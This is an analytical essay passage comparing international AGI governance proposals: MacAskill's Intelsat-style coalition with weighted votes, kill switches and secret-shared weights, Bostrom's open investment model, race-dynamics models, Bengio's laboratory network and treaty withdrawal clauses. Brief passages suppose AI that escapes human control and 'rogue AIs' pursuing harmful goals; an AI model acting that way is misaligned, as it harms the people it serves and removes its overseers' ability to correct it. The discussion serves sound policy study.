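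Everyone else would lose all AI-related trade, which at first would mean chips and software. Once AI could do most work more cheaply than people, nearly every product would involve it, and the penalty would approach a complete embargo. Even countries in good standing would not all be treated equally, since the draft treaty lists the right to buy chips at least as good as an H100 as a benefit of membership.

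### Counting the votes

MacAskill's summary describes two voting rules. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions include what goals and limits to give the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. They need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. According to Forethought, this is meant to let the United States run the project day to day while giving its partners a say on the few questions that matter most.

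The voting power of the eight smaller founders depends on who holds the other 33 percent. If every member votes, the United States needs 14.7 points beyond its own 52 to reach two-thirds. The eight founders have 15 together. If they had equal shares, losing any one of them would leave the United States short, and it would have to find the difference among other countries. The United States could block any decision by itself, since the rest have only 48.

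If the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes, but the 23 percent is still unsold or is owned by companies, only 77 points count. The United States' 52 points are 67.5 percent of that, enough to pass the two-thirds mark alone.

It is not certain that the reserved equity votes at all. The note gives votes to countries in proportion to equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and countries in good standing need not be members. There are therefore four cases:

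| Who votes besides the founders | Points voting | American share | What the United States needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in good standing, and all later buyers | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 more points |
| Later buyers only | 90 | 57.8% | 8 more points |
| Countries in good standing only | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Neither | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |

In the third case, the United States keeps its two-thirds only while votes total no more than 78 points, so it would lose it if other countries bought slightly more than 1 percent of the equity. In the last case, they would have to buy more than 11 percent. But the later shares go on sale in stages, so the project would start in one of the bottom two rows.

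The founders' rule prevents the United States from using that position. Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so the United States would need the support of five other founders for any major decision, however few other members voted. Any four founders could block a decision, including the four chip countries or the four smaller Five Eyes members.

The draft treaty leaves this rule out and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. It also counts more decisions as major than the summary does, adding the choice of company, the exclusion of would-be members, judgments about who is in good standing, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty itself. Under that text, the United States could amend the treaty on the first day without any ally's support. It could also keep its two-thirds permanently by turning away every country that wanted to buy equity and selling the 23 percent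 to companies.

MacAskill probably left the rule out by accident, since he offers the appendix as a fuller statement of the same proposal. But officials who started from the draft would be negotiating over a text that lacks the rule.

Intelsat's first treaty had a better formula, which set the required majority at a fixed margin above the largest member's vote. If the votes in favour had to exceed the American vote by, say, five points, a decision would need the support of a third of the smaller founders' equity, whoever else had bought in. Intelsat's margin in 1964 was 12.5 points, which was also about a third of the other members' combined vote.

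Even with the founders' rule, some important questions would not count as major decisions. Neither list includes changing the 10^27 limit or approving a training run outside the project, although the lists may be incomplete. Under the lists as written, the United States could let an American company exceed the limit but not a German one. The draft does require two-thirds of the votes for a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions for building larger models. This requirement would give the partners some influence over the project's own training runs.

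A LessWrong reader of Forethought's note called the plan a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes and said those countries would hold 67 percent of the votes. That is the combined share of all nine founders. Major decisions would also need the support of six founders, so the Five Eyes would have to persuade at least one founder from the chip supply chain. The criticism is more accurate for ordinary decisions, which one country would control. People in the other 180 or so countries would also have little reason to care whether one founder or six outvoted them.

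Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) suggests that the allies could not hold out for equal votes. It is a rough survey, based on about twenty hours' work and partly on conversations with language models. It reports that weighted votes make it easier to attract powerful states but leave weaker ones more open to exploitation. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, would not give the United States a weighted vote, and the United States stayed out. Countries can limit the effect of weighted votes by setting stricter voting rules for some subjects. In ITER, the fusion project, the European Union has 45 percent of the votes and the other members have about 10 percent each, but decisions on the budget and the choice of director must be unanimous.

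### Kill switches and divided weights

A country that hosts half the data centres might ignore votes once it had AGI. MacAskill therefore adds two physical safeguards against the United States. The other founders would host the other half of the project's computing power, and all nine governments would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and nobody could decrypt them without the consent of six of them.

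Forethought does not specify how many founders it would take to use a switch. The calculations here use the earlier odds for a collective off-switch, giving each government a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and a 40 percent chance of recognising a real danger. If any one of nine governments could use the switch, and each judged independently, they would stop a dangerous project 99 percent of the time but would also stop a safe one 61 percent of the time. If three had to agree, these figures would fall to 77 and 5 percent. If all nine had to agree, the United States could refuse, which would defeat the purpose.

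In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the allies owned half and destroyed them, the United States could still finish a training run in about twice the time. That might discourage a takeover some years before AGI, but it would do little to stop a government that already had the finished model and needed only enough chips to run it.

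For the weights, MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing. A simple case shows how this method works. To divide a secret number between two people, draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and give each person one point on the line. Many lines pass through a single point, so neither person can work out the number alone. Two points fix the line and reveal it. To require six people out of nine, replace the line with a curve of degree five:

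f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six of these values determine the curve and therefore s. With only five, every value of s remains equally possible, provided the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. In practice s would be the key that decrypts the weights, because a key is much shorter than the weights themselves.

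A member that left would take home one value of f, which is useless alone, instead of the copy of the model it would take from a laboratory modelled on CERN. In a discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader doubted that a project with many members could keep the technology from spreading. The reply was that Intelsat had shared all its technical information, but an AGI project could give founders only encrypted pieces of the weights.

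Dividing the key protects a model in storage better than a model in use. Chips must work on a model's weights to train or run it, so the founders would have to release the key, or the chips would have to keep it where even their operators could not read it. The company training the model also creates the weights in its own data centre before anyone can divide them, so an American company on American soil could copy them at that point. MacAskill asks for very strong security but proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible", a condition that is hard to meet for a model in daily use.

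The draft treaty mentions neither safeguard:

| Safeguard | MacAskill's summary and explanation | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes for major decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Two-thirds of founders as well | Yes | No |
| Kill switches | Yes | No |
| Divided weights | Yes, if feasible | No |
| AI not loyal to one country or person | Not specified | Yes, as an example of a limit on its goals |
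| Date for renegotiation | No | Yes |
| Withdrawal clause | No | No |

### Why Washington might agree

MacAskill writes that his plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". The country would share the cost, gain access to foreign researchers, and get first claim on the newest chips. American researchers who distrusted their government might also be more willing to work for an international project, especially if the president were unpopular among them.

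Forethought suggests that the allies could also threaten to withhold chips or lithography machines, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, or start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company that ended American dominance of the airliner market. Some countries might even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. MacAskill admits that such demands are far outside what governments would now consider, but thinks they would look different to leaders who expected to lose all their power within a few years.

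MacAskill considers two views American leaders might hold. They might think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, in which case the main attraction of an international project is sharing the cost. Or they might expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that efficiency rises by a factor of 100,000 in a year. They would then spend far more on chips and security, and threats from allies would be more credible. MacAskill thinks the international project is more likely if leaders hold the second view, but that they are more likely to hold the first.

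This weakens the case for the plan's feasibility. Leaders who expect an intelligence explosion would also see more to gain from controlling it alone. MacAskill replies that allied threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little. It would give up almost nothing under the draft treaty, but more under a plan that includes six founders' consent, foreign kill switches and a divided key. Without those safeguards, the allies would be paying for very little protection.

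In 2026 the United States cut off Fable 5, apparently without considering its allies. This gave them more reason to want guaranteed access but less reason to rely on American promises. The White House also rejects global governance of AI, so it is unlikely to give New Zealand the power to shut down data centres in Texas.

### An interim treaty with no way to leave

The draft proposes an interim arrangement. Members would make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. Forethought thinks the first AGI project might become a de facto world government, and argues that people will design permanent institutions much better after more thought and with AGI's help. It is wise not to settle the design of such institutions in a hurry, and most other plans for a single project set no date for revisiting it.

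The promise is weaker than Intelsat's. The 1964 treaty named the body that had to make recommendations, the government that had to call the conference, and the principles that any result had to respect. MacAskill's draft has only the deadline. It does not specify who would convene the talks, what majority would adopt the result, or which terms would apply if the talks failed. If members treated the new arrangements as an amendment, they would need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States could block them indefinitely. Intelsat's interim terms continued until the members replaced them, and the same would probably happen here.

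The five-year period could also start late. "If necessary", an expert committee would decide when the project had built AGI, but the draft does not say who would choose its members. If that were an ordinary decision, the United States would choose them. By MacAskill's definition, an AI that could do all scientific research but cost more than human plumbers for the same work would not yet be AGI. The project could therefore have most of the power that worries its partners before the five years began. The 2045 date limits the delay, but it is nineteen years after the proposal, while Intelsat's interim terms lasted eight and a half years.

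The timing of the talks is a larger problem. In 1964, American officials promised to renegotiate later because they expected to be weaker by then, and they were. Five years after AGI, however, the United States might have all the chips it needed, or be able to make them without Dutch machines. In that case, the allies would have lost their best threat just when they needed it. They would do better to fix the new terms in advance, for example with a 40 percent cap that took effect automatically on a set date unless the members agreed otherwise. The United States would probably resist, but it would still need the allies' chips at that point.

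MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause, although both Intelsat treaties had one and Taiwan's government used it. Under general treaty law, a state can leave a treaty without such a clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. The omission leaves practical questions open. A founder that left would still have part of the project's computing power on its soil. If it then trained a large model of its own, it might lose good standing, and with it all AI-related trade. The remaining eight founders would have to issue new shares of the key so that the departed founder could not help decrypt a later model.

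An exit clause would help the smaller founders most if they could use it early. They could then leave, and withdraw their chip exports, when the United States began to ignore them. The United States would do the most harm by leaving, since it would keep half the data centres and probably the companies that did the work. No notice period would prevent that. The only defences are the switches and the divided key, and both depend on engineering that no one has yet demonstrated at this scale.

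### What the partners would gain, and who would be left out

The plan would concentrate authority heavily, but less than a project run by the United States alone, which is MacAskill's main comparison. If all its safeguards worked, an American president could not change the AI's basic goals or release it without the consent of five other governments. MacAskill also argues that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian, because each member fears the others and few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. This argument depends on the partners having real vetoes. With the draft treaty's voting rule and none of the physical safeguards, the plan would come close to an American project with foreign investors.

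Comparing the coalition with private companies is harder, because companies could concentrate power too, as another LessWrong reader pointed out. One company might pull far ahead of the rest, and even if several kept level, their chief executives might be more alike than nine heads of government. The company's own government could intervene, but it would have to act before the company became too powerful. A treaty could commit governments to intervene in time.

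Forethought makes few confident predictions about technology in its plan. It expects the compute limit to change, leaves the choice of companies open, and postpones permanent rules. The equity shares are more rigid. Forethought defends fixed votes by arguing that after AGI a country could increase its population very fast, perhaps with digital citizens, and so take over any system based on population. The riskiest assumption is that the project would use its lead to slow down. Pausing is not on the list of major decisions, so the choice would be largely up to the United States. A government that had just spent hundreds of billions of dollars to get ahead might prefer to continue.

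The founding countries have about a tenth of the world's population. France, India, Brazil and China would have to pay to join, and poor countries would receive a small dividend and whatever access the project chose to sell. MacAskill calls this unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but accepts it because he doubts that the United States would join on any other terms. The plan promises outsiders more than MAGIC, which specified no shares, but those promises depend on the members' own judgments about good standing.

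MacAskill says his specific proposals are almost certainly off the mark, but that he published them anyway because a vague plan would be harder to criticise. Forethought does not currently intend to continue this line of work. According to a footnote, MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the note, because he now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI's improvement of its own software will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI safe.

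The case for a monopoly would be weaker if AI progress were gradual, because rivals would have time to respond to whoever was ahead and a few months' pause would matter less. It would also be weaker if customers insisted on safe products, because companies would need less protection from competition. Regulated companies would then look better than MacAskill's project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended a version of that alternative. But governments would have to choose before they knew how fast AI would improve, and by the time they found out, the allies might have lost their leverage over chips.

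## Several companies instead of one project: Bostrom's open global investment model

MacAskill's coalition would hire companies to build AGI on behalf of governments. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, tentatively recommends that companies build it on behalf of shareholders all over the world instead. The host government would regulate the work and promise not to seize the companies. He intends the model for the years before full superintelligence, and for AGI capable enough to transform the economy, the labour market and national security. Because the present situation already resembles this model, the proposal is partly an argument for keeping current arrangements, and in particular for not nationalising the leading companies.

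### One company or several

In Bostrom's most detailed example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", sells its shares on a stock exchange. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments could buy them. Even rivals of the United States could invest, up to a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. Ideally, charities with a duty to benefit humanity would own a large block. The shares would differ in voting power, with, for example, one vote for a class A share, 10 for class B and 1,000 for class C. Anyone could buy class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy class B or C. Some class C shares might go to key parties at the founding.

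AGI Corp would remain subject to American law. The government could block a dangerous product, stop work on stronger models until the company met safety standards, and require technical staff to be vetted for espionage risks. The government would also help AGI Corp gain a long lead by subsidizing it, limiting competitors' access to chips, and letting it buy those competitors without antitrust challenges.

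With several companies, governments would give no firm this special treatment, and the result would be closer to today's industry. Bostrom does not choose between the versions. If AGI is a technology like others, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it might escape human control, the leading company may need to pause at a critical moment, and by pausing it would risk losing its lead to competitors close behind.

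The single-company version could be a proposal for a privately owned monopoly. Bostrom mentions that the United States could require a licence for frontier work, issue only one, and press other countries to ban competing projects. AGI Corp would then shut out other builders much as MAGIC would.

### Comparison with the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

A "Manhattan Project for AGI" run by the American government alone would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people from ownership and influence. Bostrom doubts that Americans would have much say either, since even Vice President Truman learned of the original project only after President Roosevelt's death. Companies could also raise money privately, and their current staff and investors would be more willing to cooperate than under a government project.

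He also argues that open investment would create "a kind of dual veto", because a dangerous system could go ahead only if both the company and the government allowed it. A government project has only one veto. If the company and the government judged independently, and each recognised a real danger 40 percent of the time, as assumed earlier for a government with an off-switch, they would stop a dangerous project 64 percent of the time instead of 40. But AGI Corp and its host would not be very independent, because the government would have subsidised the company and might rely on it for defence. Bostrom also expects that fast progress would require unusually close ties between them, perhaps with officials working inside the company. With several companies, one firm's refusal would count for less, since a competitor could build the product instead.

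A CERN for AGI would be fairer to other countries than an American project, but Bostrom expects it to be slow to set up, and hard to protect from spies if it drew staff from all over the world. Intelsat is closer to his model, since its members were investors too. He would add private owners, who would have their own reasons to resist a government takeover. He also prefers company law to a new treaty because it already exists and courts have long experience with it.

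Other countries might still prefer an intergovernmental body like Intelsat, because it would seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation and they could more easily keep their profits out of reach of American taxes. Bostrom also notes that none of these bodies would by itself stop rivals, just as Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from founding a competing network, Intersputnik. If governments agreed to ban competing projects, they might be able to combine that ban with AGI Corp as well. However, he concedes that China might close its own projects in favour of an intergovernmental one but refuse to do so for an American company. That is a serious weakness, because a ban that left out China would leave AGI Corp with its strongest rival.

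### What a share would be worth

Foreign investors would have to worry that the American government might seize AGI Corp once it became powerful. Bostrom suggests public promises, laws and treaties against confiscation, holding companies abroad, and data centres in several countries. Powerful people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. As a physical safeguard, engineers could design the data centres to run only while enough foreign governments kept sending signed messages. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, it would take six governments to halt the company by withholding their messages.

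Bostrom has since added the argument that American law protects foreigners' property more reliably than it protects treaty commitments. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and in 1946 it cut Britain off from nuclear technology despite a wartime promise of continued cooperation. But the American constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and foreign owners can sue. A reader objected that nobody can rely on American promises under President Trump. Bostrom replied that foreigners still buy American assets in large amounts, which suggests they trust the country's property law more than its other commitments.

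Even if Bostrom is right, the law protects the value of an investment better than it protects control. A government could pay shareholders a fair price for AGI Corp and keep the AI. Owning a share also doesn't entitle the shareholder to use the product. Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict foreign sales of the best systems, as it did with Fable 5 in 2026. A foreign shareholder in that model's developer would have lost access like everyone else.

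Shareholders might have little influence over the company in any case. If 99 percent of AGI Corp's shares were class A and 1 percent class C, the class C owners would have 91 percent of the votes. Many savers also invest through funds whose managers vote for them. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. Bostrom compares such managers to elected representatives, but few savers choose a fund for the way it votes.

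Poor people would own very little under open investment, but Bostrom argues that they would own even less under the realistic alternatives. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares. An American national project would have a coefficient of 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. Taxes on AGI profits would spread the benefits of open investment further, and governments or charities could buy shares for people who cannot afford them.

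This is a fair reply to supporters of an American project, but less so to supporters of an international one. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about a tenth of the world's people. If each of their citizens had an equal stake, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.90, no higher than the figure for share ownership. Bostrom's figure also measures ownership rather than votes, which would be more unequal if a small group held the class C shares.

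One reader, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answered that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. Governments could still tax them more, for example with an extra 10 percent on incomes above $1 trillion.

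Selling shares to rivals would not end the race either. Bostrom, who helped develop the best-known formal argument for having fewer competitors, admits that a stake in American companies is certainly not enough at present to make other powers abandon their own efforts. He thinks it might make those efforts less urgent.

### How competition makes teams less careful

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

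A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Raising μ makes capability more important and risk-taking less important.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own, and that all choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team also takes an extra risk ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The two balance when s = μ/(en). With more teams, the gain stays the same but the loss falls, because each team is less likely to win, so teams choose less safety.

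Armstrong and colleagues find the point where no team gains by changing its own choice, for three states of knowledge. Safety can never exceed 1:

- If nobody knows any capability, every team chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows every capability, the top team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

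When μ = 2, e = 1 and each team knows only its own capability, two competing teams each set their safety at half their capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, the expected value of the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 2. Its safety therefore averages 2/3, and the chance of disaster is 1/3. With five teams, each sets its safety at a fifth of its capability. The winner's average capability rises to 5/3, but its average safety falls to 1/3, so the chance of disaster doubles to 2/3.

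The formulas give these chances of disaster as the number of teams rises from two to five:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% → 60% | 33% → 67% | 42% → 67% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% → 80% | 78% → 86% | 67% → 83% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | 0% → 0% | 3% → 1% | 10% → 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

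Knowing nothing about any team's capability, including one's own, is never more dangerous than knowing something. When a team already knows its own capability, learning about its rivals can raise or lower the danger. With two teams, it raises the danger from 33 to 42 percent in the top row of the table and lowers it from 78 to 67 percent in the middle row. Knowledge of rivals is dangerous mainly when it reveals a close race, in which the leader has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

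The model leaves out too much to be a good argument for a monopoly. In the model, a lone team has no reason to take risks, so it always chooses complete safety (s = 1). This follows from the assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up speed. A real monopoly might misunderstand the danger, or it might build a safe AI and use it to seize power, which would be a success in the model.

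### A merger or a common speed limit

Competition is also dangerous in later models, but their results differ on the effect of information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that the weaker of two states can win by luck. A number m sets how decisive a lead is, so a state that is 0.5 points ahead wins about 62 percent of the time if m = 1 and more than 99 percent if m = 10. In this model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

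In those models each team chooses once. Real companies can watch one another and respond, which makes restraint possible without a merger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, and that share a risk of disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of a rising safety threshold. If the danger is low, they race. If it is intermediate, racing and waiting for safety to catch up are both stable. If it is high, only waiting is stable. Secrecy makes such restraint harder, because a firm could build a large lead before its rival noticed. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, when the risk is high, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition.

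Inspection therefore looks more useful than the 2013 model implied, at least where companies can respond to what inspectors find. A host government could require several companies to undergo inspection without choosing one of them to build AGI.

The number of companies still matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so it might as well try to win. Below that number, giving each firm more resources can make the race safer. Mergers can help in some circumstances, and so can a public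 laboratory that puts safety first. These results give some support to pooled projects such as CFG's, provided they are as cautious as the model requires.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race with a rule that limits how much computing power every company may spend on making its models more capable. Three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show how a common rule could greatly reduce the risk while leaving all three companies separate.

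No such rule exists. In September 2026, five AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties or limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in the model, because each company would still gain as much by going faster.

The models therefore support a speed limit on all developers at least as strongly as they support having a single developer. A merger has the practical advantage of leaving fewer firms to police. But neither an American merger nor an American speed limit would bind Chinese developers, so either one would eventually need an agreement between the two countries.

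### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio's proposal lies between a single project and a market of companies. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) calls for a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. They would build AI to defend humanity against "rogue AIs", systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person set those goals. Governments would provide most of the money but not run the laboratories. A multilateral organisation would set rules for the laboratories, coordinate their work, and perhaps pool computing power and some of the funding. It would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

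MAGIC's designers kept a similar network as a fallback. Bengio prefers to start with one because it has no single point of failure. If one democracy became a dictatorship, the others would have AI of comparable strength. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, it would face several well-behaved systems at least as capable. The laboratories would try different approaches and share their results, so none should get far ahead. Gan's model supports this part of the plan. In the model, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could gain a lead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, they would share their discoveries after a delay, and companies outside the network would still race.

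The network would provide this protection but weaken security, because every laboratory would hold much of what the others knew. Bengio wants the network's defensive methods and any advances in AI capability kept secret, so that criminals and rogue AIs cannot learn to defeat the defences. If spies had a 5 percent chance each year of breaking into any one laboratory, independent of the others, they would have a 23 percent chance each year of getting into at least one of five.

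Accidents would multiply in the same way, since each of five laboratories could create a rogue AI. The plan depends on the other four being able to contain it. They might manage this if the conflict were only between computer programs, but AI that helped someone release a deadly virus could do great harm before any defence was ready. A single laboratory would have fewer accidents, but there would be no others to contain a rogue AI if it created one. The choice depends largely on whether defence can keep up with attack, which nobody yet knows.

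The network would also be hard to fund. Its defensive AI would have to match the strongest systems that companies or criminals could build, which would take something like a frontier developer's budget. Leicht estimates that a public project trying to catch up would cost about $500 billion, which suggests how much the network might need. Bengio accepts that companies could raise money faster, but he thinks investors would push them to seek market dominance and keep discoveries to themselves.

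### The three tests

A single AGI Corp would concentrate authority about as much as many of the intergovernmental plans. One American board and the American government would decide what the company built. Foreign shareholders could not block a training run unless the company adopted the switches that Bostrom treats as optional. In MacAskill's summary, by contrast, major decisions require the consent of six founders. With several companies, no single board would have as much power, although one firm might pull ahead and the host government would still regulate them all. Bengio's network would spread authority more widely, because nobody could control it by taking over one laboratory.

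Open investment with several companies requires little confident master planning, because it relies on courts, regulators and stock exchanges that already exist, and governments could change the rules piece by piece. AGI Corp requires a bolder judgment, since officials would have to choose the winner before they knew whose methods were safest. Both versions also assume that property rights will hold while AGI transforms the economy. Bostrom expects regulators to fall behind if progress is very fast, and much would then depend on the values and competence of the few people in charge. Bengio's laboratories would spread the risk over several approaches, though all of them rely on the hope that AI can provide an adequate defence against AI.

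Open investment would let more people own part of AGI than any other plan considered here, but owning a share would not guarantee an equal say in decisions. A Brazilian or Chinese saver could buy a class A share but might not be allowed to buy the shares that carry most of the votes. In the single-company version, other developers could lose their chips or even their right to build. Bengio's plan would keep non-democracies out of the laboratories but share some safety methods with every country. He also wants a link to the United Nations so that rich countries do not take all the power.

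An investor could sell shares on any trading day, without the months of notice that a treaty requires. A sale would return some money but would not stop the company. If news of a serious danger made many owners sell at once, most would get a poor price and still face the danger. Open investment also has no expiry date. Bostrom hopes that people will design better institutions after AGI, with advice from superintelligent AI, but a reader worried that AGI Corp's owners would by then be powerful enough to prevent any change. Bengio's essay contains no withdrawal rules. A country that left his network would probably still have a laboratory on its soil, with the computers and much of the knowledge the other members had shared.

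## How the proposals compare on power, planning, outsiders and exit

In the table, "not stated" marks a point on which a text is silent, and a dash marks a gap in the comparison.

| Proposal | Who may build outside it | Who decides | What it fixes in advance | Checks | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch authority, 1946 | Anyone, "safe" work only | The authority, under the United Nations, with no veto on penalties | Ownership of mines and dangerous plants | Plants spread among countries | Not stated |
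| MAGIC, 2023 | Anyone, below 10^24 FLOP | Not stated | The monopoly; the limit falls over time | Members' control of chips | Not stated |
| Treaty with a capped laboratory (TAISC), 2023 | Anyone, below 10^23 FLOP | — | Limits for outsiders and for the laboratory | A ceiling on the laboratory | — |
| A Narrow Path, 2024 | Licensed developers, below set thresholds | International oversight bodies | No superintelligence for at least 20 years | Several layers of control | — |
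| Compute organisation with an off-switch, 2026 | Anyone, below a falling threshold | An executive that members appoint; votes on penalties | Most frontier chips in a few sites | A parliament; a switch for about 30% of members | Not stated |
| CERN for AGI, Brundage's version, 2024 | Anyone at first; perhaps nobody later | Wider approval for graver decisions; no voting rule | A loose order of stages | Rivals test one another's models | Not stated |
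| European CERN for AI, 2024–25 | Anyone | Member states, with votes weighted by investment | Budget, chips, security tiers | Two expert boards; outside rivals | Few terms; CERN's seven-year minimum as a model |
| Blueprint, 2025 | Anyone | Leaders whom governments oversee; no voting rule | Very little | Outside rivals | Not stated |
| Intelsat for AGI, 2026 | Anyone below 10^27 FLOP; above it, with approval | The United States alone, except on major decisions | Shares of equity and votes | Consent of six founders, kill switches, divided weights; none is in the draft treaty | Not stated; new terms due by 2045 at the latest |
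| Open investment, 2025 | With several companies, anyone; with one, perhaps nobody | Company boards and the host government | Very little | Courts, regulators, optional foreign switches | Sell the shares |

Most of the plans that would stop others from building AI contain no terms for leaving. One exception is Miotti's draft treaty, which lets members leave with six months' notice. The European plan and the Blueprint contain almost no terms for leaving, but this matters less because a member that left could keep building AI on its own.

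It is also a serious problem that MAGIC doesn't specify who decides. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), provides for democratic oversight and would allow development once world leaders and AI experts had determined that it was safe and beneficial. But leaders and experts may disagree, and someone would then have to make the final decision.

### Leaving a monopoly

A monopoly lasts only as long as nobody else is allowed to build AGI. If members can leave and train their own models, the ban binds only the states that still want it, and the first to leave will probably be the one closest to building AGI alone. If members can't do that, membership is compulsory in practice, even if every state signed freely. Compulsion may be justified when one country's mistake could kill people everywhere, but a state should check the voting rules before it joins, because they will be its only protection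 afterwards.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let a state withdraw, but the state would lose its vote and remain subject to the prohibition on working towards superintelligence. Under *Article XV*, it would have to hand its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to the treaty's agency or make them permanently inoperable. After it left, members could still take "Protective Actions" against it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. The treaty would also deny AI chips to states outside it, including those that never joined.

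The incentives in this clause look wrong, because a government that follows the procedure loses its chips, while one that stops cooperating keeps them and risks the same Protective Actions it would have faced anyway if it later tried to build superintelligence. The drafters, who write that they are not well versed in international law, could reduce the problem by letting a departing state keep its chips for ordinary work under inspection.

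Notice periods give the remaining members time to react to a withdrawal, but the departing state can also use that time to prepare. Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than most. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less. Finke based the figure on how fast an outsider could build a large data centre, but a member might already have one. It could write software and collect data during the notice period, then start training as soon as its withdrawal took effect.

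Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is fighting a war when its twelve months' notice of withdrawal runs out stays bound until the war ends. An AGI treaty could similarly suspend withdrawals while the project was training its strongest model, when a defector would have the most to take. However, worried members would also most want to leave during that training.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, let any party end it for everyone by giving two years' notice once a minimum term was nearly over. This should discourage a country with a lead from leaving, because leaving would also free its rivals from the limits, but Japan still gave notice in December 1934.

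If an agreement expires on a set date, no single country has to be the one that deserts it. But Finke thinks developers who expected the limit to lapse would spend the final years preparing to race, so the limit might have to cover their preparations too. Finke also thinks lobbyists would focus their efforts on the expiry date. Extending an agreement may not save it if its members have fallen out. The United States and Russia extended New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, for five years in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty has since expired.

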